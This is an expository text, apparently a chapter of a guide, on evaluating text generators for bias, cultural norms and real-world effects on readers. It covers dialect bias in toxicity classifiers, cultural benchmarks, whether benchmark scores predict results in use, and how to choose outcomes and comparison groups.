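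In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in and asked them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave tweets in African American English an average of 0.44 for whether they could offend anyone, compared with 0.55 from raters who weren't told the dialect. The raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figure is not necessarily the right one. Still, the tweets were the same, so part of the bias came from what the raters knew or assumed about the speaker.

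The error can spread from classifiers to generators. Developers "detoxify" a language model by removing training text that a classifier scores as toxic, or by steering the model away from such text. A developer who filtered tweets with the first classifier would remove nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and a tenth or less of the other inoffensive tweets. The model would be trained on less of the dialect and would probably become worse at understanding and writing it, even as its toxicity score improved.

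In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people rated 15 posts, and those who were more conservative gave higher toxicity ratings to African American English. Classifiers trained on labels from language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, instead of from human raters, still flag the dialect more often than standard American English.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five moderation systems, including two recent ones based on language models, in eleven languages. The systems had to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar, such as an insult containing the word "queer" and the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights." In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic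 and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

They also found that a system can appear fairest in the language it handles worst if the evaluator reports only false alarms. A system that flags almost nothing in a language raises few false alarms there, but it also misses the abuse.

### What cultural benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks can save an evaluator some of the work of collecting norms. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built *NormAd* from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with communities around the world. They used GPT-4 to turn its etiquette rules into 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. In one, a dinner guest in Egypt empties his plate to show he enjoyed the meal. A model has to judge whether this is acceptable. The correct answer is no, because guests there leave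 a little food to show that the host provided plenty.

When the prompt stated the relevant rule, GPT-4 answered 87.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 95.6% for people. When the prompt named only the country, the best models answered 51% to 56% correctly. Even these older models could apply most norms they were given, which suggests that a team can prevent many failures by finding the norms and including them in the generator's instructions.

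A model that can judge a dinner guest's behaviour may still break a norm in its own replies. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms that apply between people from norms that apply between a person and an AI system. A rule about tipping waiters is of the first kind. A chatbot's advice should reflect the rule, but the chatbot cannot break it. A rule against bringing up someone's wealth or relationships uninvited can apply to the chatbot itself. People may also want more deference from a chatbot than from another person.

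Their taxonomy describes a norm by six features:

- the culture it belongs to;
- the situation in which it applies;
- whether it concerns people, AI systems or both;
- whether it governs behaviour, belief or language;
- whether it states what people do or what they should do;
- whether law or social pressure enforces it.

To test the taxonomy, Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each norm from NormAd. One model judge identified the norms relevant to each prompt, and another looked for violations in the replies. When the prompt did not name a country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms for AI systems at a rate of 23%, GPT-4o at 11% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 5%. All three broke fewer norms from Western countries such as Sweden than from China or South Korea. The figures are provisional because the researchers have not yet checked the judges against human experts, and because the norms come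 from a guide to how people treat each other.

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) test for harm instead of etiquette. They started from questions in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and used a language model without safety training to write hostile versions for 11 cultures. They kept questions that GPT-4 classified as harmful and that Perspective scored above a threshold for toxicity. Seven undergraduates per culture then voted on whether each question was relevant and made sense.

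This procedure finds crude prejudice but is likely to miss harm in polite language, because a toxicity score decides which questions enter the test. Results also changed when the researchers spread a question over a conversation of five to eight turns that gradually became more provocative. Llama 2 (13B) gave harmful answers to 10% of the single questions and 48% of the conversations, while the rate for another model, Zephyr, fell from 45% to 37%. The ranking of the models therefore depended on whether the test was a conversation.

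That result fits Oh and colleagues' argument that people enact culture in their interactions, so a test of isolated answers misses part of it. Users from different cultures differ in how directly they phrase requests, how much warmth they expect and how they correct misunderstandings. Taarof consists of repeated offers and refusals, but the benchmark scores only one reply. A model could correctly decline the coffee the first time and then keep refusing long after an Iranian would have accepted.

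Single-reply tests are still useful, because one reply is enough to show that a chatbot has failed if it accepts the free taxi ride. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, so a team whose users will hold long conversations needs to test conversations too.

### Why a country is not one community

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 papers and found that most divided cultures by country or language, leaving dialects and social relationships little studied. In one of their examples, tofu pudding is usually sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a benchmark with one answer for China would mark one region's answer wrong.

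The researchers who built these benchmarks know that their data simplify cultures. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant culture of each country. Banerjee and colleagues use language as a proxy for culture, which groups Brazil with Portugal. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2024) review more than 300 papers and warn that researchers risk oversimplifying identities where they lack detailed data, most often for cultures that are already under-represented.

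A national norm may not fit every group of speakers. The dialect studies found that classifiers misread African American English, even though it belongs to the country and language for which developers have the most data. The heritage speakers in the taarof study gave the expected reply 60% of the time, so an app for Iranian families in Canada that followed the textbook rules might strike some of its younger users as stiff. An evaluator can use a national norm as a guess about what readers expect, then test it on those readers.

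### Finding the norms for a particular product

A team can do this with a fairly small study of its own. For example, a hotel company that wants a generator to answer messages from Korean guests should begin by describing the setting: who writes, on what occasions, in whose name the reply goes out, and whether guests know that a machine wrote it. A complaint about a dirty room calls for a different tone from a question about breakfast, and guests may excuse an informal phrase from a young receptionist that would annoy them in an automated reply.

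Next, the team recruits judges from the people the replies will affect. For the hotel, these are Korean guests of different ages and the staff who deal with the results of a bad reply. If a text discusses a group of people, the panel should include members of that group even when they are not the readers. Students are easy to recruit, but they may not share an older guest's expectations about forms of address. Because people aged 50 or over take part less in online panels, Davani and colleagues aimed for them to make up at least 15% of raters in each region. They still fell short in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. They also required fluent English, which was necessary for their comments but would exclude many of the hotel's guests.

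The judges can then help the team find the norms. Interviews work best when the team asks about actual events, such as the last message from a business that irritated the guest. Interviews will miss implicit norms, so the team should also show the judges sample replies and ask them to rewrite any that seem wrong. If most judges change the same verb ending, the team has found a norm that nobody mentioned.

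The team can then change one detail at a time, such as the guest's age or the seriousness of the complaint, and see whether the verdict changes. Sabadin and colleagues construct such a pair from the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless if an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. Pairs like this make good test cases, and CASE-Bench uses them in this way. The team can stop interviewing when new judges raise no new norms, and should set aside some examples for the final test.

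The judges' ratings of the generator's replies depend on how the question is worded. Sap and colleagues' raters, when given no information about dialect, gave tweets in African American English an average score of 0.33 when asked whether a tweet offended them, but 0.55 when asked whether it could offend anyone. The hotel mainly needs an answer to the first question, whether this guest would mind this reply.

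Rating scales can also distort comparisons between cultures. According to research cited by Oh and colleagues, Chinese and Japanese raters tend to choose the middle of a scale, while Americans give high scores more readily. A difference between two groups' averages may therefore reflect rating habits. Asking judges which of two replies they would rather receive avoids much of this problem.

The report should give the results for each group, with the number of judges and how far they disagreed. It should also give the number of judges who said they did not understand a text. In Davani and colleagues' study, those answers made up about 6% of responses in North America and Western Europe but only 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, so discarding them removes a larger share of responses from some groups than from others.

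Once people have established the norms, a model judge can apply them to thousands of replies. In the taarof study, GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies, but it was given the expected behaviour. A model that isn't given the norm may default to the dominant culture in its training data, which is the failure the test is supposed to detect. The team should therefore compare the model's verdicts with those of each group of judges on the examples the team set aside.

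### When groups disagree or a norm does harm

Sometimes no reply suits every group. Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B would accept one reply, while 70% of A and 65% of B would accept another. If A makes up 80% of readers and B the rest, the first reply has the higher average acceptance, 76% to 69%. If each reply is instead scored by its acceptance in the least satisfied group, the second scores higher, 65% to 20%.

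Averaging lets a large group outvote a small one every time, while the other rule lets a small group block a text that everyone else needs, such as frank advice about contraception. More data would not settle which rule to use, because that depends on how much each group's objections should count. The team should choose openly and before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick the rule under which its product passes.

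Offering different versions avoids some of these conflicts, provided that users choose for themselves. Rao and colleagues argue that models should adapt to users' stated preferences and not impose cultural norms. Guessing preferences from a user's apparent background can produce stereotypes. In one of the taarof role-plays, a woman in Iran offered a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o, playing the co-worker, declined because sharing food was supposedly inappropriate given their genders. Declining at first is good taarof, but the custom in this situation does not depend on gender. A benchmark that checked only for a refusal would have missed the stereotype.

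Following a community's norms can also mean siding with some of its members against others. Banerjee and colleagues started from survey questions, including one about whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. In a community where most people say yes, most judges might approve a reply that urged a woman to give up her job. She belongs to the community too, but her interests could be ignored in a majority vote. Oh and colleagues write that recognising cultural differences does not require accepting every norm uncritically, but they do not say which ones to reject.

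A team can ask separately whether readers would find a text fitting and whether it could harm someone. Judges from the community can decide matters of tone, forms of address and directness, where deferring to them usually carries little risk. For content that could endanger people or deny them equal treatment, the team sets limits in advance that apply regardless of how well the judges rate the text.

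But the people who set the limits have their own culture and can mistake unfamiliar language for harmful language. The crowd workers who labelled African American English offensive may well have thought they were protecting people from abuse. A team should therefore have to state whom the text would harm, and how, before it overrules a community's judgment.

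## Checking whether a benchmark score predicts results in the intended use

A team that knows its readers' norms and has found suitable judges can test every candidate generator on its own task. This takes time and money, while benchmark scores for most models are free to look up. But a team can rely on those scores only if they have predictive validity, meaning that they predict results in its intended use, and good scores alone don't establish that. The customer-support software described earlier recognised most emails correctly but didn't speed up the answers, and good marks on medical exam questions have not predicted how well people do with a chatbot's help.

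### How to test predictive validity

Suppose the hotel company is choosing among ten generators. It looks up each one's benchmark score. Then it has all ten answer the same sample of guests' messages, with the instructions and settings it would use in service. Its judges rate the replies without knowing which generator wrote them. The company now has two rankings of the ten generators, one from the benchmark scores and one from the judges' ratings.

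Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a generator's two ranks and *n* is the number of generators, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated.

A high correlation does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose the two rankings of ten generators agree except that the benchmark's first comes third with the judges and its third comes first. Then Σ*d*² is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/990 = 0.95, because the benchmark still separates good generators from poor ones. Yet a company that bought the benchmark's winner would get the third-best generator, and the benchmark reverses the order of the top three, which are probably the only ones the company would consider. A benchmark can also pick the best generator despite a low correlation.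 If it ranks the best of seven first but reverses the order of the other six, ρ is −0.25.

The company should therefore also check whether the generator it would choose by benchmark score does best with the judges and, if not, how much worse it does than the best one. If guests would accept 90% of its replies and 91% of the best generator's, the mistake hardly matters, but a gap of 20 points would matter.

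A benchmark may also predict results only because larger and newer models do better at almost everything, in which case any general test would predict them equally well. To check this, the company can predict the judges' ratings from model size and a general test, then add the benchmark and see whether the predictions improve for generators left out of the calculation.

By this stage the company has tested all ten generators on its own messages, so it doesn't need the benchmark for this purchase. The check becomes useful later, when the company has to decide which new versions to test fully, or when another team with a similar use can apply the result.

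### Gender bias in stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues carried out this kind of test for gender bias. They took their benchmark task from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. It is the test described earlier that uses unfinished sentences such as "Sailor is". Lum and colleagues ran it for 40 occupations, 20 in which most workers are men and 20 in which most are women. They rescaled the probabilities of a male and a female next word so that the two add up to 1, and calculated three metrics:

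- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the male and female probabilities, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average of the male probability minus the female one.
- Stereotype is the average probability of the gender that is more common in the occupation, minus the probability of the other.

Suppose a model gives the male word a probability of 90% for carpenters and 10% for nurses. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its skew score is 0 because the gap toward male for carpenters cancels the gap toward female for nurses. A model that always chose the male word would score 1 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype over the 40 occupations.

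For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, personas (sketches of imaginary users for product design), and short paragraphs for English learners. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and the shares of male and female texts replaced the probabilities in the three formulas.

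The comparison with the benchmark covered seven models: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The rank correlations between the benchmark and each realistic task were as follows.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and no metric or task has a positive correlation throughout. Choosing a model by its benchmark scores worked no better than choosing at random. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one, with 13 billion parameters, scored best on all three benchmark metrics. It was the least biased in three of the nine realistic comparisons, which is what a random choice would achieve on average. Among all seven models, the one chosen by the benchmark was the least biased in none of the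 nine comparisons, while a random choice would average between one and two. In an earlier version of the study, Lum and colleagues used a stereotype test from a different benchmark, in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The Llama 2 model chosen by that version was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons.

Some of these choices are hard to interpret because Lum and colleagues counted the lowest score as the least biased, even when it was negative. A model that wrote only about women would have a skew of −1 and be ranked the least biased. Neutrality doesn't have this problem, and its correlations are the weakest of the three.

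Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another either. This comparison included GPT-4 and Mixtral, which the first left out because their providers did not release next-word probabilities. Averaged over the three metrics, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. For a team choosing a generator, this may matter more than the benchmark's failure. It suggests that a realistic test designed for another product may be no better a guide than the benchmark, so a publisher of bedtime stories, for example, would have to test models on bedtime stories.

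Within a single model, the benchmark was more informative. For each size of Llama 2, Lum and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark ranked the 40 occupations in the same order as the realistic tasks did. When they averaged results over ten wordings of each prompt, 22 of the 27 correlations were positive, with a mean of about 0.31. On the stereotype metric, the benchmark correlated strongly with the personas for the two larger models (0.89 and 0.80), but negatively with the bedtime stories for all three. They describe the occupation-level correlations as mostly close to zero, but their full set includes comparisons of a single wording with the average of ten. The benchmark might help a team that has already chosen a model find occupations whose personas need checking, even if it can't help the team choose the model.

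### How much seven models can show

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the nine correlations in the table is that high, but if the true correlation were a moderate 0.5, only about one in six studies of this size would find a significant result. A study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The highest correlation in the table, 0.57, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

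The results on choosing a model are equally uncertain. Even a benchmark that picked the right size of Llama 2 half the time would be right in three or fewer of nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time. The nine comparisons here all used the same three models, so they provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

Noise in the scores also weakens the observed correlation. Lum and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed the benchmark results more than it changed the results of the realistic tasks. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, the share of each test's variation that is not noise. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.5. The two kinds of bias may therefore be more closely related than the table suggests.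 But a published score includes this noise, so the observed correlation is the relevant one for a team using that score, unless the team averages results over many wordings.

Failing to find a correlation therefore doesn't show that none exists. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using the standard benchmarks as proxies for bias in real use. Even without proof that a benchmark is useless, the lack of evidence that it works is reason enough for a team to stop relying on it and test the product directly.

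### Other comparisons of bias tests

Studies with other models and methods have had similar results. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined WEAT, a popular test for bias in word embeddings. They deliberately made embeddings more or less biased and used them in programs that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. They then checked whether changes in the WEAT score correlated with changes in the programs' performance gap between groups.

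Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, no correlation held for every task and language. The clearest correlation, which was moderate and positive, appeared in the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the strongest result there because WEAT and the pronoun test both rely on common words for careers. For English hate speech, changing the bias by adjusting finished embeddings produced a positive correlation with one measure of the performance gap, but changing it by altering the training text produced a negative one, so the combined data showed no correlation.

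This study tested more models than the study by Lum and colleagues, so a small sample is less likely to explain its finding. But the models classified text rather than generating it, so the finding applies to text generators only by analogy.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models, such as BERT and GPT-2, on two measures of bias inside the model and four measures of bias in its output, including the toxicity and sentiment of generated text. The 24 correlations between the two kinds of measure for gender, race and religion ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 11 were positive.

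Cao and colleagues then looked for reasons, and noted that one of their internal measures compared groups by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the other measures concerned toxicity. When they replaced the word lists with toxic and non-toxic words, the correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender and from 0.19 to 0.56 for religion, but stayed at 0.41 for race. Many of the new correlations were still not significant, and they could run the generation test on only 12 of the 19 models. However, the increase for gender suggests that some benchmarks fail to predict because they measure something slightly different from the problem of interest.

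A model's test results can change with the settings used to generate text. In a small test with GPT-2, Cao and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are, from 0.5 to 1. The share of generated sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A team that tests a model at one temperature and uses another in its product may therefore get misleading results, even if it tests the model on the product's actual task.

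*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns the stereotype benchmark BBQ into a storytelling test. In one item, a man and a woman have both left graduate school. The BBQ question is which of them decided to pursue a different career, and the right answer is "unknown". In the story version, "one" of them leaves to marry and adopt children while "the other" has a job offer, and the model continues the story. If the model writes that the woman always dreamed of a family, the continuation follows the stereotype.

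Jin and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in English and Korean. Models with less bias on the multiple-choice questions did not write less biased stories. In English the relation was close to zero (p = 0.83), and in Korean it was slightly negative (p = 0.048). The Korean result is weak evidence of a reversal, because it barely passes the usual threshold and was one of four such tests. Within families of models, the more capable ones tended to show less bias in their answers but more in their stories. In Korean stories, GPT-3.5 was the least biased of the ten models and GPT-4o the most. The mismatch between answers and stories may arise because newer models have learned to answer "unknown" to this type of question, which doesn't help when the task is to invent a character.

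This comparison shows that changing a test's format can change the ranking. Because it includes only tests, and no product that people use, it doesn't show which format would predict bias in, say, a storytelling app.

### A metric that did predict the outcome

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, found a metric that performed much better. They studied allocational harms, in which a group unfairly loses access to something such as a job. Ten models scored résumés for four positions and graded essays by native speakers and learners of English. The researchers then simulated many rounds of selection, choosing the highest-scoring candidates in each.

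They measured two outcomes. The selection gap is the difference between two groups in the share of candidates the model selects, and the qualified gap is the same difference among qualified candidates only. They compared each outcome with four bias metrics calculated from the models' scores. The first is the difference between the groups' average scores. The second and third, Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance, measure how far apart the two groups' score distributions are. The fourth, rank-biserial correlation, compares each candidate in one group with each candidate in the other. It is the share of these pairs in which the first group's candidate ranks higher, minus the share in which the second group's does.

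| Metric | Résumés, selection gap | Résumés, qualified gap | Essays, selection gap | Essays, qualified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score difference | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The rank-based metric did better because selection depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose a model gives four candidates from group A scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.20, and four from group B scores of 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.29. Both groups average 0.77, so the average difference is zero, but an employer who interviews the top three will see only people from group A. If each candidate from group A is paired with each from group B, group A's candidate ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and lower in 4. The rank-biserial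 correlation is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which reveals the disparity.

The résumé scores looked rather like this, with most bunched near the top and a few extremely low. The essay scores were more symmetrical. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this symmetry is why the average difference predicted the essay outcomes fairly well and, for the selection gap, did nearly as well as the rank-based metric. So the average can work, but a team can't know whether it will without looking at its own scores.

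The researchers also used each metric to rank the ten models by fairness. They compared each ranking with the ranking by actual selection gaps, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The rank-based metric scored at least 0.95 on both tasks. On the résumé task, the other metrics often ranked more biased models as fairer.

This is good evidence that a bias metric can predict which groups a selection will favour, but the comparison was easier than the one Lum and colleagues made. The metric and the outcome both depended on the order of the same scores for the same kind of candidates, whereas a benchmark usually has to predict results on a different task. The employers were also simulated. In a real company, a recruiter might overrule the model or follow it only when the scores confirm a first impression. Employers can already apply the lesson, though, by calculating bias from the quantity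 that will determine the decision. If a recruiter will read the top five résumés, the audit should measure bias in who reaches the top five.

### Benchmarks of general ability

The problem extends beyond bias. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether four popular benchmarks of common sense predict performance on eight other tasks that need it, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and following how objects change during a story. They used 23 models, which gave them a better chance of detecting a relation than most of the bias studies had.

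Some benchmarks predicted task results very well. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a task about characters who hold false beliefs. But for most tasks, the benchmarks poorly predicted which model would do best. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a benchmark and a task, only modestly better than the 7.7 or so expected if the two rankings of 23 models were unrelated. Typically, about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task. Models with better benchmark scores were sometimes significantly worse at understanding what a speaker implies.

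Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether the benchmarks improved predictions based on model size and general tests such as grammar and mathematics. They fitted the predictions to five families of models and tested them on the sixth. They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Adding the common-sense scores raised *R*² from −0.28 to 0.48 for the false-belief task and from 0.04 to 0.45 for following physical changes, but it stayed negative for sarcasm. In a separate analysis that controlled for size, family and general scores, no benchmark was significantly related to any task, but 23 models were too few for a firm conclusion with that many controls.

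Researchers have published cleaned or reworded versions of all four benchmarks, but none was systematically better than the original at predicting the other tasks. The reworded WinoGrande was much worse, with a correlation of 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original. Correcting bad questions is still worthwhile, but a corrected benchmark isn't necessarily more useful for choosing a model.

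Similar subject matter didn't guarantee that a benchmark would predict a task either. Gevers and Daelemans expected a benchmark of social reasoning to predict social tasks best, and benchmarks of physical reasoning to predict physical ones, but overall the matched pairs correlated less than the mismatched ones. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the two best-predicted tasks resemble the benchmarks in what the model has to do, which is to pick the option consistent with a belief or a series of events. The better results in the bias research fit this idea, since those metrics used the same career words or toxic words as the outcomes they predicted, or depended on rank as those outcomes did. However, the researchers noticed most of these resemblances after seeing the results, so a close resemblance is a reason to try a benchmark but doesn't prove that it works.

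Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer current. Gevers and Daelemans's study includes Llama 3, Gemma 2 and some considerably older models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) does cover frontier models, and tests economic benchmarks in two ways. A structural test checks whether scores behave as though they measured a single ability, and a predictive test checks what the scores predict. The two tests disagreed, so showing that a benchmark is internally coherent isn't enough to establish that its scores are predictive.

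Researchers can also compare benchmark scores with people's preferences. LMArena ranks models by having people vote for the better of two answers. According to *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), a model that scores higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, does not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. However, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) shows that researchers can adjust existing benchmarks to predict preferences between models, and that the adjusted versions also work for larger models not used in the adjustment. A company with enough preference data from its own users might be able to do the same, although this would predict what users prefer, which is not always what helps them.

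### How often benchmark developers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with the help of 29 experts. They examined construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. Predictive validity is one kind of evidence for construct validity.

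About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. A short discussion of similarities and differences can count as a comparison, so probably fewer papers measured whether scores predict results in real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the test. Only 16.0% of the papers reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a lead of one or two points is due to chance.

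The counts are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a good benchmark can fail to predict results in use. Students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so the exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not show how well the model handles larger numbers. Someone choosing a model to explain household bills would want to know that, and could find out only by testing it on some bills.

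### Using a benchmark whose validity is unknown

Most teams will find no study that links a benchmark to their use. They can still use the benchmark to draw up a shortlist, as long as it isn't too short. If the benchmark's ranking were unrelated to performance on the team's task, a shortlist of the top three out of seven generators would include the best one only 43% of the time. A simple precaution is to add one or two low-ranked generators that are attractive for other reasons, such as price. If one of them beats the top-ranked ones on the team's own task, the team should test more of the generators it rejected.

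Even a benchmark that accurately predicts the text a model produces in use may predict harm poorly. Every study in this section compared scores with other scores or with simulated decisions, and none measured an effect on a reader. Lum and colleagues chose bedtime stories because stereotypes in the stories might influence which jobs children think they can have, but they acknowledge that they did not test for that effect. They also warn that a language teacher shouldn't rely on the study's exercises to choose a model.

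Each step between the benchmark and the real-world effect weakens the prediction. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.7 with stereotypes in the stories a model writes, and those stereotypes correlate at 0.7 with what children come to believe. If the benchmark is related to the beliefs only through the stories, its correlation with them is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in beliefs. The second 0.7 is invented, because none of these studies asked children about their beliefs.

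## Choosing the outcomes, the comparison and the order of studies

A team studying how a generator affects readers has to choose what to measure in them. A worry such as "this advice may harm some readers" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which readers, what kind of harm, or whether they would have been better off with advice from somewhere else.

### From a worry to an outcome

The team can make the worry testable by writing out the steps through which the harm would happen. For Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, they might be these:

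1. The chatbot recommends a daily calorie deficit. Reviewers can count such replies.
2. A user reads the recommendation. The product's logs may show whether she opened it.
3. She comes to believe that she should eat less. A questionnaire can ask about this before and after.
4. She starts skipping meals. The team can ask her two weeks later.
5. Her eating disorder gets worse. A clinician can assess this after some months.

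Counting replies takes an afternoon and involves no patients, but an evaluator who stops there has to assume that the other four steps follow. A clinical assessment measures the harm directly, but it takes months, and by then many other things will also have affected the patient.

Measuring whether people act on advice, as well as how they fare afterwards, helps explain the result. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it, yet their well-being was no different from the control group's. If the researchers had measured only well-being, they could not have told whether people had ignored the advice or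 followed it without benefit.

The longer the gap before follow-up, the more participants a study loses. About 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants came back for the second session. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 (37.1%) answered again after about a year. If people who are doing badly are less likely to return, such a study will underestimate harm. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

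Some harms are hard to express as an outcome. Reiter's *More on evaluating impact* describes how Savoldi and colleagues measured bias by the time people needed to edit it out of a text. This quantifies a subtle fault, but it measures the editor's work, not the harm to a reader who receives the unedited text.

### Benefits, harms and who bears them

A single score can hide a harm behind a benefit, so the team should measure harms and benefits separately. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a well-being app did better than the control group on positive feelings such as calm, but the app made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or anger (p = 0.93). With a combined mood score, the app would have seemed to improve mood in general, which might mislead a clinic looking for help with anxiety.

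The team also has to distinguish the user's success from the system's. According to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), evaluators can ask whether users do their task better or whether the system fulfils its purpose. A hotel's chatbot may close a guest's request while leaving the guest unsure whether anybody will come. When *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested chatbots in customer service with simulated customers, the customers who doubted themselves had the highest average score for completed tasks (78.7) but the lowest for having their needs met (37.1).

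A system may help one group at another's expense. When the customer-support software that Braun evaluated began to sort emails by urgency, the wait for a first answer fell from 293 to 260 minutes for urgent requests but rose from 300 to 491 minutes for low-priority ones. The company may well have wanted this trade, but a report on urgent emails alone would have missed the longer waits.

A text generator can also affect people who never use it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. It found that seeking advice from AI can change how willing users say they are to ask a human. The friends and partners whom the advice concerned did not take part, so the study could not measure how the advice affected them.

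Averages are a poor way to detect harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of one user in 100 by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ) and has no effect on the rest. Average well-being then falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. A trial that counted the people who got much worse would need far fewer participants.

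### What to compare the generator with

The right comparison depends on the decision the team has to make:

- Comparing the generator with no system shows whether it is worth having at all.
- Comparing it with the previous version shows whether to upgrade.
- Comparing it with a human shows whether it could take over that person's work.
- Comparing it with a fixed text shows whether generating new text adds anything to a leaflet.

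Teams easily forget to compare generated text with fixed text, which is cheap and can be checked in full by experts before anyone reads it. In a trial of computer-written letters to smokers, Reiter and his colleagues found the highest quit rate among people who had received a standard letter, though the difference could have been due to chance. For Tessa's new feature, the natural comparison was the prewritten answers it supplemented.

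A comparison with humans can make a system look better or worse than it should. To decide whether to close its helpline, NEDA needed to compare Tessa with trained staff. Once the helpline had closed, the relevant comparison was with what callers would do without Tessa, which might be to search the web or get no help.

A large number can mislead without a comparison. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 76% of the people who had advice sessions said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had only chatted about hobbies. The advice sessions raised the figure by about 16 percentage points. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

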